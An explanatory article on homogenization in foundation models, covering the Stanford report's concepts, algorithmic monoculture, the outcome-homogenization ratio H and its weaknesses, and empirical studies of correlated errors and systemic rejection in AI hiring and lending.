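# Homogenization and outcome homogenization in foundation models

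## What the 2021 Stanford report meant by homogenization

In discussions of artificial intelligence, homogenization means the tendency of many separate AI applications to rely on the same few methods and models. This use of the word comes from *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021), an August 2021 report for Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models in which more than a hundred researchers surveyed a new way of building AI systems. They saw large gains in the trend, but also a danger that applications built on the same model may all fail together. A year later, some of the same researchers examined how this could affect people. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) used the term "outcome homogenization" for cases where the same individuals or groups get bad results from every decision-maker.

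The worry about homogenization is that applications share components, that this sharing makes their failures fall on the same people, and that this is unjust. Each claim can be true without the one after it, and the 2021 report is mostly about the sharing of components.

### Foundation models and the history of sharing

A foundation model is a model trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many different tasks. Examples in 2021 were BERT and GPT-3, which handle language, and CLIP, which relates images to text. The training usually needs no human labels. BERT, for instance, learned by predicting words blanked out of sentences, so it could train on almost any text. These models are called foundations because they are general but unfinished. A company that wants to sort customer complaints still has to adapt the model, either by fine-tuning (training it further on examples of the task,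 which changes its internal parameters) or by prompting (describing the task in words, without changing the parameters). Bommasani and Liang added in *Reflections on Foundation Models*, an October 2021 post, that nobody should assume a foundation is good, and that the existing ones were shaky in significant ways.

In the 2021 report, Bommasani and colleagues used "homogenization" to mean the "consolidation of methodologies" in machine learning, in which developers in many different fields come to build their systems in the same few ways. They described three stages. In the 1990s, programmers stopped writing out how to do each task, because one generic learning algorithm, such as logistic regression, could infer this from examples in many different fields. For images and language, though, experts still had to hand-craft the features that the algorithm used. Around 2010, with the rise of deep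 learning, neural networks began to learn their own features from raw pixels, and the same network architecture could serve many applications. From the end of 2018, after BERT, many applications came to share the trained model itself.

That last step differs in kind from the other two. Two applications that use logistic regression share a learning algorithm, but each makes mistakes that come from its own data. If they are instead built on the same copy of BERT, they start from the same learned parameters and inherit any false or ugly associations those parameters encode. A specific flaw in one model can therefore pass directly into many applications.

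By 2021, homogenization had gone very far in language research, where almost all the best systems were adaptations of a handful of models such as BERT, RoBERTa, BART and T5. The same basic design, the Transformer, was also spreading to images, speech, protein sequences and molecules. This evidence is about research labs, and the Stanford report had much less on deployed products because companies kept their practices private. Its main example was Google's search engine, which used BERT as one of its signals.

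The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that a small number of models underpins applications in healthcare, finance, education and other domains, but it doesn't give a count. The best current figure covers only finance. In the *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, Garvey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that 63% of the financial firms they surveyed run internal workflows built on outside foundation models. OpenAI supplies 76% of firms, Google 57% and Anthropic 35%. These shares total well over 100%, so many firms use more than one supplier, and each supplier sells several models. The survey therefore shows heavy reliance on three companies, which is a weaker finding than reliance on one model.

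Other measures point to less concentration. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of AI supply chains, describes the market for frontier models as fragmented by usage, and its sample includes 164 such models released in 2025 alone. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) finds that concentration among models with openly available weights was high before late 2022, then fell steeply, especially from early 2024. The consolidation that the Stanford group described was real, but concentration has not risen consistently since.

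### Leverage, and the single point of failure

Sharing a model lets a lab improve every application built on it by making the model more robust or less biased. This matters most in fields such as medicine and law, where data for a particular task may be scarce and a general model can compensate. The risk is that every application also inherits the model's defects. Bommasani and colleagues compared such a defect to a badly made part that goes into many cars or aeroplanes, and called the shared model a single point of failure.

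Both arguments depend on adapted models inheriting properties from the original model, so anyone who doubts that flaws are passed on should have some doubts about the benefits too. The two cases differ somewhat, because a developer who adapts a model checks that the ability he wants has come through but is unlikely to check for a flaw that nobody has noticed yet. The report describes adapted models as "blindly" inheriting such flaws.

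"On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models" summed up the significance of these models in two words, homogenization and emergence. Emergence means that a system's behaviour arises from training and is not explicitly designed. The report's chief example was in-context learning, the ability to take on a new task from a prompt. This ability appeared in GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters compared with GPT-2's 1.5 billion, although OpenAI had neither trained for it specifically nor expected it. Flaws can emerge in the same way. Unlike a standardized bolt, a foundation model has no full specification to test it against, so developers may discover a defect only after many applications depend on the model. The report therefore concluded that "aggressive homogenization through these models is risky business."

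The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt responded to the report in *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models* (2021). He agreed with its two themes, emergence and homogenization, but complained that it had not taken them to their conclusions. He added that homogenization creates inertia, because the shared base is hard to change, and that even known faults such as harmful stereotypes remained unfixed. He also used "emergence" in a different sense, to mean a qualitative change caused by an increase in quantity, as ice melts when the temperature rises. In this sense, new behaviour can appear suddenly. Steinhardt estimated that a new capability takes between six months and five years to go from nascent to ubiquitous, while institutions often need years or decades to respond.

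If he is right, the leverage argument is somewhat weaker, because a repair that would reach every application does no good until somebody can make it. But his evidence was a few examples, and the financial survey gives some reason to hope that firms can switch models faster than he feared, since many already deal with several suppliers. That reason is weak, because switching helps only if the new model doesn't have the same fault.

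### The narrower sense, and algorithmic monoculture

"Homogenization" takes on a different meaning about 150 pages into the Stanford report, in the chapter on the ethics of scale by the philosopher Kathleen Creel and eight co-authors. They note that institutions currently make decisions in many different ways. If institutions automate those decisions with adaptations of one foundation model, a person may get much the same judgment from each one, and the result could be "consistent and arbitrary rejection, mis-classification, or ill-treatment of individual decision subjects." They call this homogenization, citing work by Creel and Deborah Hellman on arbitrary exclusion.

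The opening chapter uses "homogenization" to describe how engineers build things, while the ethics chapter uses it to describe a harm to a person. A reader who misses this change in meaning will assume that every shared model harms someone, but that link has to be shown. Creel and her co-authors claimed only that homogenization has the *potential* to amplify bias and arbitrary exclusion. They wrote that it could also standardize bias, so that the same people suffer repeated injustices that might otherwise have been distributed among more people.

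The 2021 Stanford report borrowed its term for the underlying condition, algorithmic monoculture, from Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021). Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The comparison is with farming, where a single pathogen can destroy a region's crop if every field holds the same plant. Kleinberg and Raghavan wanted to show that monoculture can do damage even without such a shock.

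In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. They choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. A firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluators or use a ranking from a single vendor, whose algorithm is more accurate. If both use the algorithm, they get the same ranking, including its mistakes, and the firm that hires second gets the second candidate on it. If that firm used its own evaluators instead, it would have an independent ranking of the remaining candidates. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under two conditions on how rankings go wrong, however good the human evaluators are, there is some more accurate algorithm that each firm does best to adopt whatever its rival does. Yet the two firms would together hire better people if both kept their evaluators.

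The loss in this theorem falls on the employers. Each firm always hires exactly one person, so the same number of candidates go without a job whether or not the firms share an algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan called it a significant concern that a shared algorithm might lock some applicants out of the whole market, but their proof does not address this.

In 2022 Bommasani and colleagues widened the definition of monoculture to include systems built in similar ways, for example from the same training data or foundation model. Few rival companies run exactly the same system, so a strict definition would have missed most of what worried them. One case they had in mind was the software American colleges use to manage enrolment. A policy analyst, Alex Engler, had found between five and ten prominent vendors of it, with markedly similar methods. Under the wider definition, two systems that share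 one dataset and two identical systems both count as monoculture, so the label alone no longer indicates how alike the decisions will be. The stricter definition is also still in use. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) define monoculture as a single algorithm making all decisions of a certain type, and polyculture as different algorithms making different decisions. They also warn against settling the matter by a quick analogy with agriculture.

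The ethics chapter of the 2021 report goes on to say that homogenization is "not inevitable." It notes that developers were deliberately bringing a broader range of perspectives into their training data. It also cites research showing that dialogue systems behave differently on measures of social bias when they adopt the personas of different demographic groups, so developers might use varied personas to draw more varied text from a single model. These reasons apply to homogenization in what a model writes, but they do little for a job applicant who gets the same low score from the same model at forty companies. The chapter's earlier point that developers can impose constraints during adaptation to remove an unwanted behaviour is more relevant to that applicant. Developers would have to know about the behaviour first, though, which emergence makes difficult.

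### What can be homogeneous

The word "homogenization" can refer to at least four things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another. *Shared methods* means developers use the same algorithms or architectures, as when Transformers spread from text to proteins. *Shared models* means applications start from the same trained parameters. *Similar outputs* means what people or systems produce becomes more alike. *The same outcomes for the same people* means each person gets the same result everywhere, as when an applicant is turned down by every company.

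Outputs can become more similar in some ways than in others. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, compared 61,565 programs that contestants submitted between 2019 and mid-2026 to 285 competitions on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning contests. After AI coding assistants arrived, the programs grew more alike in their literal wording, including variable names and arbitrary default values, but he found no comparable narrowing in how contestants approached the problems.

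The ethical argument depends on the step from shared models to shared outcomes. The usual support for that step is a statement in the abstract of the Stanford report that "the defects of the foundation model are inherited by all the adapted models downstream." This is a strong empirical claim, although it reads like a consequence of the definition. For a flaw in a foundation model to hurt the same person twice, it must survive two separate adaptations, each of which may have altered the parameters involved. Both applications must use the faulty part of the model. The flaw must also apply to the information each application receives about that person, though one may receive a résumé and the other a credit history. Finally, the harm occurs only if nothing else in either system, such as a human reviewer or a second source of information, corrects the mistake.

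Elsewhere the report's wording is more cautious. The body says that AI systems "might" inherit the biases of a few models, and the ethics chapter calls for more research on how far similar training data causes uniform failures in adapted models. When Bommasani and colleagues tested this in 2022, they were surprised to find that sharing a foundation model did not always make outcomes more homogeneous, and that the effect depended a good deal on how the model was adapted.

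Systems built on different models can still make the same mistakes. The 2021 report gives the example of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Models trained on it often learn to recognize a cow by the green grass behind it, whoever trains them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, separately developed models may also come to process information in similar ways and so share weaknesses. A list of which companies use which model can therefore lead readers to overestimate or underestimate how often the companies' systems fail the same people. Finding out requires checking how each person fares across those systems.

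## Outcome homogenization: the definition and the measure

Bommasani and colleagues introduced outcome homogenization with the example of companies that screen résumés to decide which applicants to interview. If all the companies make the same decision about every applicant, some people get an interview everywhere and the rest get none. A person suffers a systemic failure when every decision-maker they deal with gives them a bad outcome. Outcome homogenization is the extent to which particular people or groups suffer systemic failures.

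The definition also applies to decisions made without algorithms. Human hiring managers also agree with one another, because they want similar employees or share the same prejudices. But companies' needs differ, résumés are imperfect guides to performance, and some companies are much more biased than others. The economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters found that 21% of firms accounted for 46% of the racial bias in interview decisions. So an applicant whom one company rejects has some chance at the next, and the worry is that similar algorithms would remove it.

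Bommasani and colleagues define outcome homogenization differently in the two versions of their paper. The preprint's abstract refers to "negative outcomes from all decision-makers", while the conference abstract refers to "the same outcomes across different deployments", which would also cover someone whom every company accepts. Outcomes can therefore be homogenized under the conference wording but not under the preprint's. Suppose three companies screen four applicants. All three accept Ann, and each also accepts a different one of the other three applicants. Each company rejects half the applicants, so by chance one person in eight would be accepted by all three, but here one in four is. Yet nobody is rejected by all three. Both versions use the same formula, which counts only failures, so the preprint's wording fits it better.

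### The ratio

For each company i and each person, let Fᵢ be 1 if the company fails that person and 0 if it doesn't. The average of Fᵢ over everybody, written E[Fᵢ], is the company's failure rate. If you multiply one person's F values for all k companies, the product is 1 only when every company failed that person. The average of this product is therefore the observed rate of systemic failure. The measure, H, divides it by the product of the separate failure rates:

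H = E[F₁ × F₂ × … × Fₖ] / (E[F₁] × E[F₂] × … × E[Fₖ])

The denominator is the independence baseline, the rate of systemic failure expected if the companies' failures were statistically independent. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the comparison with job applicants. The observed rate is how often firms X, Y and Z all reject the same applicant, A. The baseline is how often X rejects B, Y rejects C and Z rejects D, where B, C and D are three applicants picked at random.

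H is 0 if nobody suffers a systemic failure and 1 if systemic failures are as common as the baseline predicts. If H is above 1, failures fall on the same people more often than chance would explain.

Take two lenders and 1,000 applicants who would all repay. Each lender wrongly refuses 200 of them, or 20%. How many people can't borrow at all depends on how the mistakes overlap:

| How the mistakes fall | Both refuse | Only one refuses | Neither refuses | H |
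|---|---|---|---|---|
| On different people | 0 | 400 | 600 | 0 |
| Independently | 40 | 320 | 640 | 1 |
| On the same people (one shared model) | 200 | 0 | 800 | 5 |

The lenders issue 400 wrongful refusals in every row, an average of 0.4 per person. With a shared model, fewer people are wrongly refused at least once than with independent mistakes (200 instead of 360), but five times as many are refused by every lender. Whether that is worse depends on how much more a second refusal harms someone than a first. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues argued in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) that going from no acceptances to one usually matters much more than going from one to two. That seems right for loans and jobs, and an average error rate can't reflect this difference.

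The raw rate shows how many people are shut out, which is what matters to them, but it combines the systems' inaccuracy with the overlap in their mistakes. Two independent lenders who each wrongly refuse half their applicants will both refuse 25% of them. That is more than the 20% in the bottom row of the table, even though the lenders' mistakes overlap no more than chance predicts. Bommasani and colleagues divided the rate to separate the overlap from the inaccuracy. They were especially concerned about highly accurate systems, where a good average can hide a few people whom every system fails. They accepted that the raw rate is sometimes the better number because it reflects both problems.

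The formula assumes that everyone deals with every decision-maker, which real applicants don't. An appendix gives a version that counts only the companies each person applied to. In that version, people who applied once move H towards 1, because for them a systemic failure is the same as a single rejection. This matters in practice because 84% of the applicants in the 2026 hiring data had applied for only one position. In that study, Bommasani and colleagues compared the observed and expected rates separately for each number of applications.

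### Measuring groups, and what that misses

Researchers often can't follow one person across several companies, either for privacy reasons or because the companies serve different people, as when they hire in different states. For these cases Bommasani and colleagues defined a group version. It multiplies each group's failure rates across all the systems, takes a weighted average over the groups, and divides by the same baseline as before:

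H(group) = Σ W(g) × [FAIL₁(g) × … × FAILₖ(g)] / (E[F₁] × … × E[Fₖ])

Here FAILᵢ(g) is system i's failure rate for group g, and W(g) is the group's weight. The paper offers three weightings. The uniform weighting counts all groups equally. The worst-group weighting puts all the weight on the group with the highest rate of systemic failure. The average weighting gives more weight to more common groups, but it multiplies a group's shares of each dataset, so minorities get much less weight than their share of the data. If one group makes up 10% of the people in each of two datasets and another makes up 90%, the smaller group gets a weight of about 1%.

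The group version can miss homogenization entirely, as a four-person example in the appendix shows. Alice and Angelique belong to one group, and Bob and Bernardo belong to another. Two systems both misclassify Alice and Bob but get Angelique and Bernardo right. Each system has a 50% error rate, so the baseline is 25%. Both systems fail the same 50% of people, so individual H is 50% / 25% = 2. At the group level, each system fails half of each group, so each group's joint rate is 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%, and group H is 1 under all three weightings.

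If the second system instead fails Angelique and Bernardo, nobody suffers two failures, so individual H drops to 0 while group H stays at 1. The group version treats failures within a group as if they were independent, so it measures only the overlap that comes from group membership. A standard fairness test, which compares error rates between groups, would find no gap in either case. In the first case both systems fail Alice and Bob, but no breakdown by group would reveal this unless each group held only one person.

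A gap between groups does not guarantee homogenization either. Suppose one company wrongly rejects 30% of one group and 10% of another, equally large group, and a second company does the reverse. Both companies have a threefold gap, but group H is only 0.75 with uniform weights. If both were biased against the same group at these rates, it would be 1.25.

Bommasani and colleagues also found almost no linear correlation between the group measures and accuracy across the 60 sets of models in their foundation-model experiments (R² no higher than 0.06). They defined unfairness as the variance in systemic failure between groups. The worst-group measure correlated with unfairness almost perfectly for images (R² of 1.0) but only weakly for text (R² of 0.13). The other two measures had almost no linear relationship with unfairness.

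### How large can H get?

For two systems, a statistician might use covariance, which subtracts the baseline rather than dividing by it, as H does. The lenders with a shared model have a covariance of 0.20 − 0.04 = 0.16. If they wrongly refused 2% of applicants instead of 20%, covariance would fall to about 0.02, even though both lenders would still wrongly refuse the same applicants. Bommasani and colleagues preferred the ratio because covariance depends so directly on the failure rates.

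But H also depends on the failure rates. At a failure rate of 2%, the same complete overlap gives an H of 50, up from 5. If k systems each fail at rate p, the share of people whom all of them fail can't exceed p, and the baseline is pᵏ. The ceiling on H is p/pᵏ, or p¹⁻ᵏ, which is 2 for two systems that fail half the time and 10,000 for three that fail 1% of the time. An H of 2 means total overlap for two systems with a 50% failure rate, but for two with a 1% failure rate it means that each fails just 2% of the people whom the other fails. This is a serious weakness in a measure designed for comparing systems of different accuracy.

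The authors also discussed an alternative, MinExp, which has a fixed maximum. For simple failures, it divides the observed rate by the failure rate of the best system, so complete overlap always gives 1. But independence no longer gives a fixed value. It gives 0.2 for the two lenders with 20% failure rates and 0.01 for two with 1% failure rates. The authors recommended H as the default, partly because it has a simple probabilistic interpretation.

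Measuring homogenization by the difference between observed and expected rates of systemic failure can lead to the opposite conclusion from measuring it by their ratio. Toups and colleagues studied commercial systems that identify emotions in photographs of faces, and sorted the photographs by how much ten human labellers disagreed about them. As disagreement rose, the difference grew but the ratio shrank. Toups and colleagues and the 2026 hiring study both plot the observed and expected rates side by side, which is safer than reporting only the difference or the ratio. Toups and colleagues do this for every possible number of failures, so readers can also see whether all the systems succeed together more often than expected.

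### Errors, rejections and hard cases

The formula doesn't specify what counts as a failure. In experiments with labelled data, it can mean a mistake. Hiring has no agreed right answer, so there it usually means any rejection, and H can then be high when nothing has gone wrong. For example, if 20% of applicants would default on a loan and two perfect lenders both refuse exactly those people, H is 5, the same as for the shared faulty model. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledged that some people may deserve rejection everywhere, such as would-be lawyers who haven't passed the bar exam. The 2026 hiring study counts any rejection as a failure, and its authors had no independent measure of how good the applicants were. They say this affects their finding of homogenization.

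Restricting failures to mistakes doesn't remove the problem, because some cases are harder than others for everyone. Toups and colleagues built a simple model of this, in which a fraction of cases is hard, every system fails more often on those, and failures are otherwise independent. To match the commercial systems they studied, about a quarter of cases had to be around 3.5 times as error-prone as average. With those numbers, each of the two lenders wrongly refuses 70% of the hard quarter and about 3% of everyone else, which still averages 20%. About 12% of applicants are then wrongly refused by both lenders, and H is about 3.1, even though the lenders share no data, model or vendor. Hedden and Raghavan similarly point out that a candidate whom every algorithm ranks in the bottom tenth will lose out everywhere under polyculture too.

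Toups and colleagues nonetheless defended the independence baseline. Their main reason was that hardness depends on who is judging. A photograph may be easy for people and hard for every current model, perhaps because the models have similar designs or the same gaps in their training data. Correcting for that kind of hardness would remove some of the effect they wanted to measure. They added that a person whom every model fails suffers the same consequences whatever the cause. This second reason supports measuring systemic failure, but it doesn't help show that shared components cause it.

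*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) shows that measured excess agreement between models depends heavily on the choice of baseline. The study used the answers of 72 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, and of 451 mostly open-weight models to 11,994 harder ones. With a baseline that adjusted only for each model's overall ability, the models agreed far more than expected. A second baseline used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each question along with the ability of each test-taker. With this baseline, much of the excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than expected.

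Despite this result, a second experiment by Jo and colleagues suggests that the earlier findings were not an illusion. They trained 57 models to predict from census data whether a person earned over $50,000. Forty were random forests, which combine many decision trees and tend to make similar mistakes. When they analysed the forests alone, the excess correlation almost disappeared, because the method had classed whatever forests get wrong as difficult. It reappeared when they added other kinds of model. The same thing happened when they started with OpenAI's language models and added other companies' models. Correcting for difficulty can therefore hide shared failings, especially when the systems under study are very similar.

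Jo and colleagues also proved that for any pattern of agreement, some baseline can explain it away. In the lender example, if the 200 people whom the shared model refuses are labeled "hard" and the other 800 "easy", a person's label determines both lenders' decisions. Learning one decision then tells you nothing more about the other, so by that standard the lenders are independent, although they run the same model. The data can't rule out such a baseline, so Jo and colleagues advise researchers to decide on theoretical grounds what a baseline may explain away, try several reasonable ones, and investigate if the results differ. When they did this with their own larger set of models, they still found some monoculture, since the models clustered by developer and family and not by subject, but they couldn't tell whether any remained in the smaller set.

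Their experiments measured agreement between pairs of models on test questions, and they didn't recalculate H for job applicants or borrowers. The objection still applies to H, because H adjusts for each system's failure rate but not for anything about the person.

The closest thing to a reply is a check in the 2026 hiring study. Bommasani and colleagues used data from Kline, Rose and Walters, who had sent about 83,000 applications from fictitious applicants to 108 large American companies, most of which probably didn't share a screening vendor. The independence baseline predicted the rate of systemic rejection very well in this data (p = 0.69 for a difference), but clearly failed in the data from a single vendor. Bommasani and colleagues took these results as support for the baseline.

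The check is limited because Kline and his colleagues designed the résumés to be about equally appealing to each employer, apart from traits they wanted to test, such as race, age and gender. This removes most of the difference between strong and weak applicants, and that difference might be what makes real rejections coincide. The result is good evidence that these employers didn't reject the same people for no reason, but it can't establish what rate to expect among real applicants of varying quality. A cleaner test would keep the people and tasks fixed and change only what the systems share. Hard cases would then raise H on both sides of the comparison, and if failure rates also stayed level, any remaining difference would be much easier to attribute to the sharing.

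## Whether shared components lead to the same people being failed

In their 2022 paper, Bommasani and colleagues proposed the component-sharing hypothesis, which is that deployed systems produce more systemic failures when they share components. They tested it on two components, training data and foundation models. Sharing training data mostly led to more systemic failures, as they predicted, but sharing a foundation model sometimes led to fewer.

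### Shared training data

The data experiments used three datasets, each with two or three outcomes to predict about the same person. A wrong prediction counted as a failure. In the German Credit dataset, which covers 1,000 contracts, one model predicted whether a person was a good credit risk and another predicted whether the amount of credit exceeded 2,000. The tasks for US census data on 3.6 million people were to predict employment, income relative to the poverty line, and health insurance. The tasks for records of 21,790 American law students were to predict whether a student passed the bar exam and whether they got above-average grades.

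Bommasani and colleagues trained models under two conditions. In one, every model learned from data on the same people, for example the same 500. In the other, each model learned from its own sample of the same size, drawn at random from the same dataset. They did this with four families of model (logistic regression, support vector machines, boosted decision trees and small neural networks) and averaged 25 runs for each sample size.

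H, the ratio of observed to expected systemic failures, was generally higher when the models shared training data than when they were trained on separate samples. Error rates were nearly identical in the two conditions, so the difference would not show up in accuracy alone. A likely reason is that any random sample has gaps. If a shared sample happens to include few self-employed people, all the models trained on it may do badly on the self-employed, whereas separate samples have different gaps.

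Logistic regression on the census data was an exception, with H sometimes as high or higher when the models were trained on separate samples. The paper notes that few people are failed by every model, so small changes in training can shift that number considerably. In the census data, the effect was clearest for small training sets, as expected, since large random samples from one population are much alike. For the credit and law-school data, though, a gap in H remained even at training-set sizes where the error rates had converged.

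This is the best causal evidence for the hypothesis, because the experiments kept the people, tasks and type of model the same. It may understate the effect, since datasets that companies collect separately will differ more than two random samples do. But it is evidence about errors, and some errors help people. A model that wrongly predicts that a student will pass the bar has "failed" that student by this definition. The experiments show that shared data makes errors fall on the same people, but not that those people are then unable to find a job or a loan.

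### Shared foundation models

For images, Bommasani and colleagues trained one model to detect earrings and another to detect necklaces in photographs of celebrities. They built the models in three ways. Training from scratch used CLIP's architecture but started from random parameters. Linear probing kept CLIP's parameters fixed and trained only a simple classifier on CLIP's features. Fine-tuning started from CLIP's parameters and allowed all of them to change during training.

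Training from scratch gave the highest H, followed by probing and then fine-tuning. If sharing a foundation model homogenizes outcomes, probing should give the highest H and training from scratch the lowest. The order of probing and fine-tuning fits this hypothesis, but the result for training from scratch contradicts it.

The authors conjectured that the models trained from scratch picked up the quirks of the celebrity photographs because they had seen nothing else. CLIP had already learned from a far larger set of images and text, which may have kept the models built on it from doing the same. On this account, the models with no foundation model in common still shared the component that mattered, their training data. That is plausible, but the authors proposed it after seeing the result and did not test it. Almost any two systems share something, so the hypothesis that shared components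 lead to the same people being failed doesn't predict much if researchers can decide afterwards which component counted.

The text experiments adapted the language model RoBERTa to four tasks, using film reviews, news articles, Yahoo text and forum posts labelled for hate speech. They compared probing, fine-tuning and BitFit, which retrains only the bias parameters (constants that a network adds at each layer). BitFit leaves 99.92% of RoBERTa's parameters unchanged, and fine-tuning leaves 0%. Probing gave the most homogeneous outcomes, as predicted. BitFit and fine-tuning gave about equally homogeneous outcomes, although by the count of shared parameters BitFit should have been almost indistinguishable from probing. The count is evidently a poor measure of how much two models have in common. Fine-tuning can change every parameter slightly and leave the model behaving much as before.

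No individual appeared in more than one of the four text datasets, so the RoBERTa result can't show that anyone was failed twice. It measures homogenization only between groups, defined by whether a text used female words such as "she", male words or neither. The experiment also had no condition without a foundation model.

More importantly, neither experiment compared systems built on the same foundation model with systems built on different ones. That is the choice companies face, since hardly any would train a large model from scratch. The 2022 results show that the adaptation method matters, but not whether using several suppliers would help.

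### Commercial systems and language models

Toups and colleagues compared the answers of three commercial products for each of three tasks (judging the sentiment of a text, reading emotions in faces and recognizing spoken commands) on eleven datasets between 2020 and 2022. In every dataset, all three products failed together more often than they would have if their errors were independent. On one set of spoken digits, for example, the error rates were 22%, 26% and 47%, which would give about 2.7% joint failures if the errors were independent, but the observed rate was 12.9%. When one product improved, on average only 10% of its gains were on cases that both other products got wrong, although such cases made up 27% of those it could have fixed.

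Toups and colleagues couldn't test whether shared components were responsible, because they knew too little about how the companies had built the products. They also found a reason to be cautious about blaming shared software, since two board-certified dermatologists had more homogeneous outcomes than two AI models did on 656 photographs of skin lesions. Doctors share training and textbooks, which could also be called shared components.

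Researchers sometimes know which components language models share. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 349 models on one set of multiple-choice questions, 71 on another, and 20 on scoring how well résumés matched job descriptions, using 1,800 pairs. Among the 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. Among the 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. In that larger group, having the same developer added 6.6 percentage points to the agreement and having the same architecture added 7.6, so these components account for only a modest part of the agreement above chance. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even after allowing for developer and architecture.

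Kim and colleagues then simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If all the firms ranked applicants identically, 75% of people would get no interview anywhere. If 20 firms each ranked them independently at random, 0.3% would get none. When the 20 firms used a variety of language models, about 20% got none, far fewer than with identical rankings but far more than with independent ones. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some of these applicants may have been a poor fit for the job.

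However, the same paper found that when each firm could hire only one person, the applicants who found jobs got firms they liked better if every firm used the same model, because the highest-ranked applicants had several offers to choose from. But applying to more firms helped less under a single model. Applying to 30 firms instead of one made a match about twice as likely, compared with seven times as likely when firms chose at random.

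Jo and colleagues found that accounting for question difficulty removes much of the excess agreement in such multiple-choice data. Two studies from September 2026 are relevant to the excess agreement that remains.

Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, asked ten open-weight models from ten companies to choose between pairs of invented candidates for jobs in 76 occupations. They tested each model as a base model, trained only to predict text, and again after post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and give useful answers. They counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models usually preferred the rival. If each model had chosen by coin toss, about 1% of candidates would have been excluded. The base models excluded 5.6%, and the post-trained models excluded 17.3%.

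Most of that increase probably comes from the models getting better at identifying qualified candidates, which leads them to agree more often. After post-training, measures of how well a candidate matched the vacancy explained 16.5% of the variation in the models' choices, up from 9.3%, and agreement unrelated to demographic traits rose about four times as much as agreement in bias. But post-training also made eight of the ten models less favourable to older applicants. Afterwards, the exclusion rate was 20.1% for people over 40 and 14.5% for younger people with the same qualifications. Bone and colleagues suspect that such shared biases arise partly because developers use common public datasets for post-training, though they could examine the intermediate stages of only one family of models.

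The other study, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), tested much stronger language models on judging which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time on one benchmark, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Errors were about as correlated between leading models from different companies (average correlation 0.42) as among three Gemini models (average 0.40). The correlation between leading models and small open-weight ones was only 0.07.

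Adjusting for difficulty barely changed the result on this benchmark. That isn't conclusive, because Hossain and colleagues estimated difficulty from the small models, and different items may be hard for those models. Some of the shared errors could also be cases where the benchmark's answer is wrong and good judges would all disagree with it. Hossain and colleagues say their experiment does not identify the cause. Still, buying a model from a different company seems to give much less independence than one might hope, at least among models of similar ability.

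### One vendor and 156 employers

These tests all used benchmarks or simulated applicants. "Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring", the 2026 study by Bommasani and colleagues, used decisions about real people. It covers 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 applicants to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. One vendor, pymetrics, screened all the applications.

Applicants to these employers played 12 or 16 short online games meant to measure traits such as processing speed, altruism and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to tell at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from random people in its database. The model then gave every applicant a score between 0 and 1. The study treats scores below 0.5 as "do not recommend", which applied to 41.8% of applications on average. It counts these as rejections because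 positions drew about 2,400 applications each and a human was unlikely to look at the low-scoring ones. The study did not have data on the employers' final decisions.

For every number of applications, more people were rejected everywhere they applied than the baseline predicted. Of the 35,712 people who applied to four positions, 10% were rejected from all four, while independent rejections at the average rate would give roughly 3%. Of the 522 who applied to exactly ten, 4% were rejected from all ten, compared with about 0.02% by the same rough calculation. The figure for ten has had more attention, but it is much less reliable because it represents only about 21 people.

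The study also found racial disparities that disappear when all positions are pooled. About 26% of applications from Black applicants and 15% of those from Asian applicants went to positions where the model recommended their group at less than four-fifths of the rate for the most-favoured group. A gap that large can prompt an investigation under US employment guidelines.

Economists usually can't tell whether people who were rejected everywhere they applied would have done better by applying elsewhere, but an algorithm can be rerun to find out. Bommasani and colleagues had pymetrics score a random sample of applicants with every model it could still apply, which gave results for 939 people and 495 models. No one was rejected by all 495, and the least successful person was recommended by 52.

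The authors also simulated a more realistic search, since people don't apply for 495 jobs. For each person, they found everyone who had been screened by at least one of the same models, and listed all the models that had screened those people. They assumed that people who share a model look for similar work. The lists averaged 145 models per person, and the authors drew applications from them at random. It took 25 applications to bring the rate of systemic rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if rejections had been independent.

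### What explains the repeated rejections

*AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the researchers' summary of the study for Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, states that their findings suggest "market concentration matters." The data show that rejections by this vendor's models coincide, but it is much harder to establish whether they coincide because the employers share a vendor.

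Two features of the real applications could produce an excess without any deeper similarity between the models. People who get a job stop applying, so those who reach their fourth or tenth application will tend to be people whose earlier applications failed. The study also counts positions rather than models, and pymetrics had only 555 models for 1,746 positions. Some people may have applied for several jobs at one employer and got the same score from the same model each time. Models shared between companies contribute less, because there were 42 and very few applicants were scored by the same one at two employers.

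The simulation avoids both problems because it used distinct models to score a random sample of people, whether or not they had found work. It is therefore better evidence than the headline 4% figure, and it still shows rejections overlapping much more than chance would predict.

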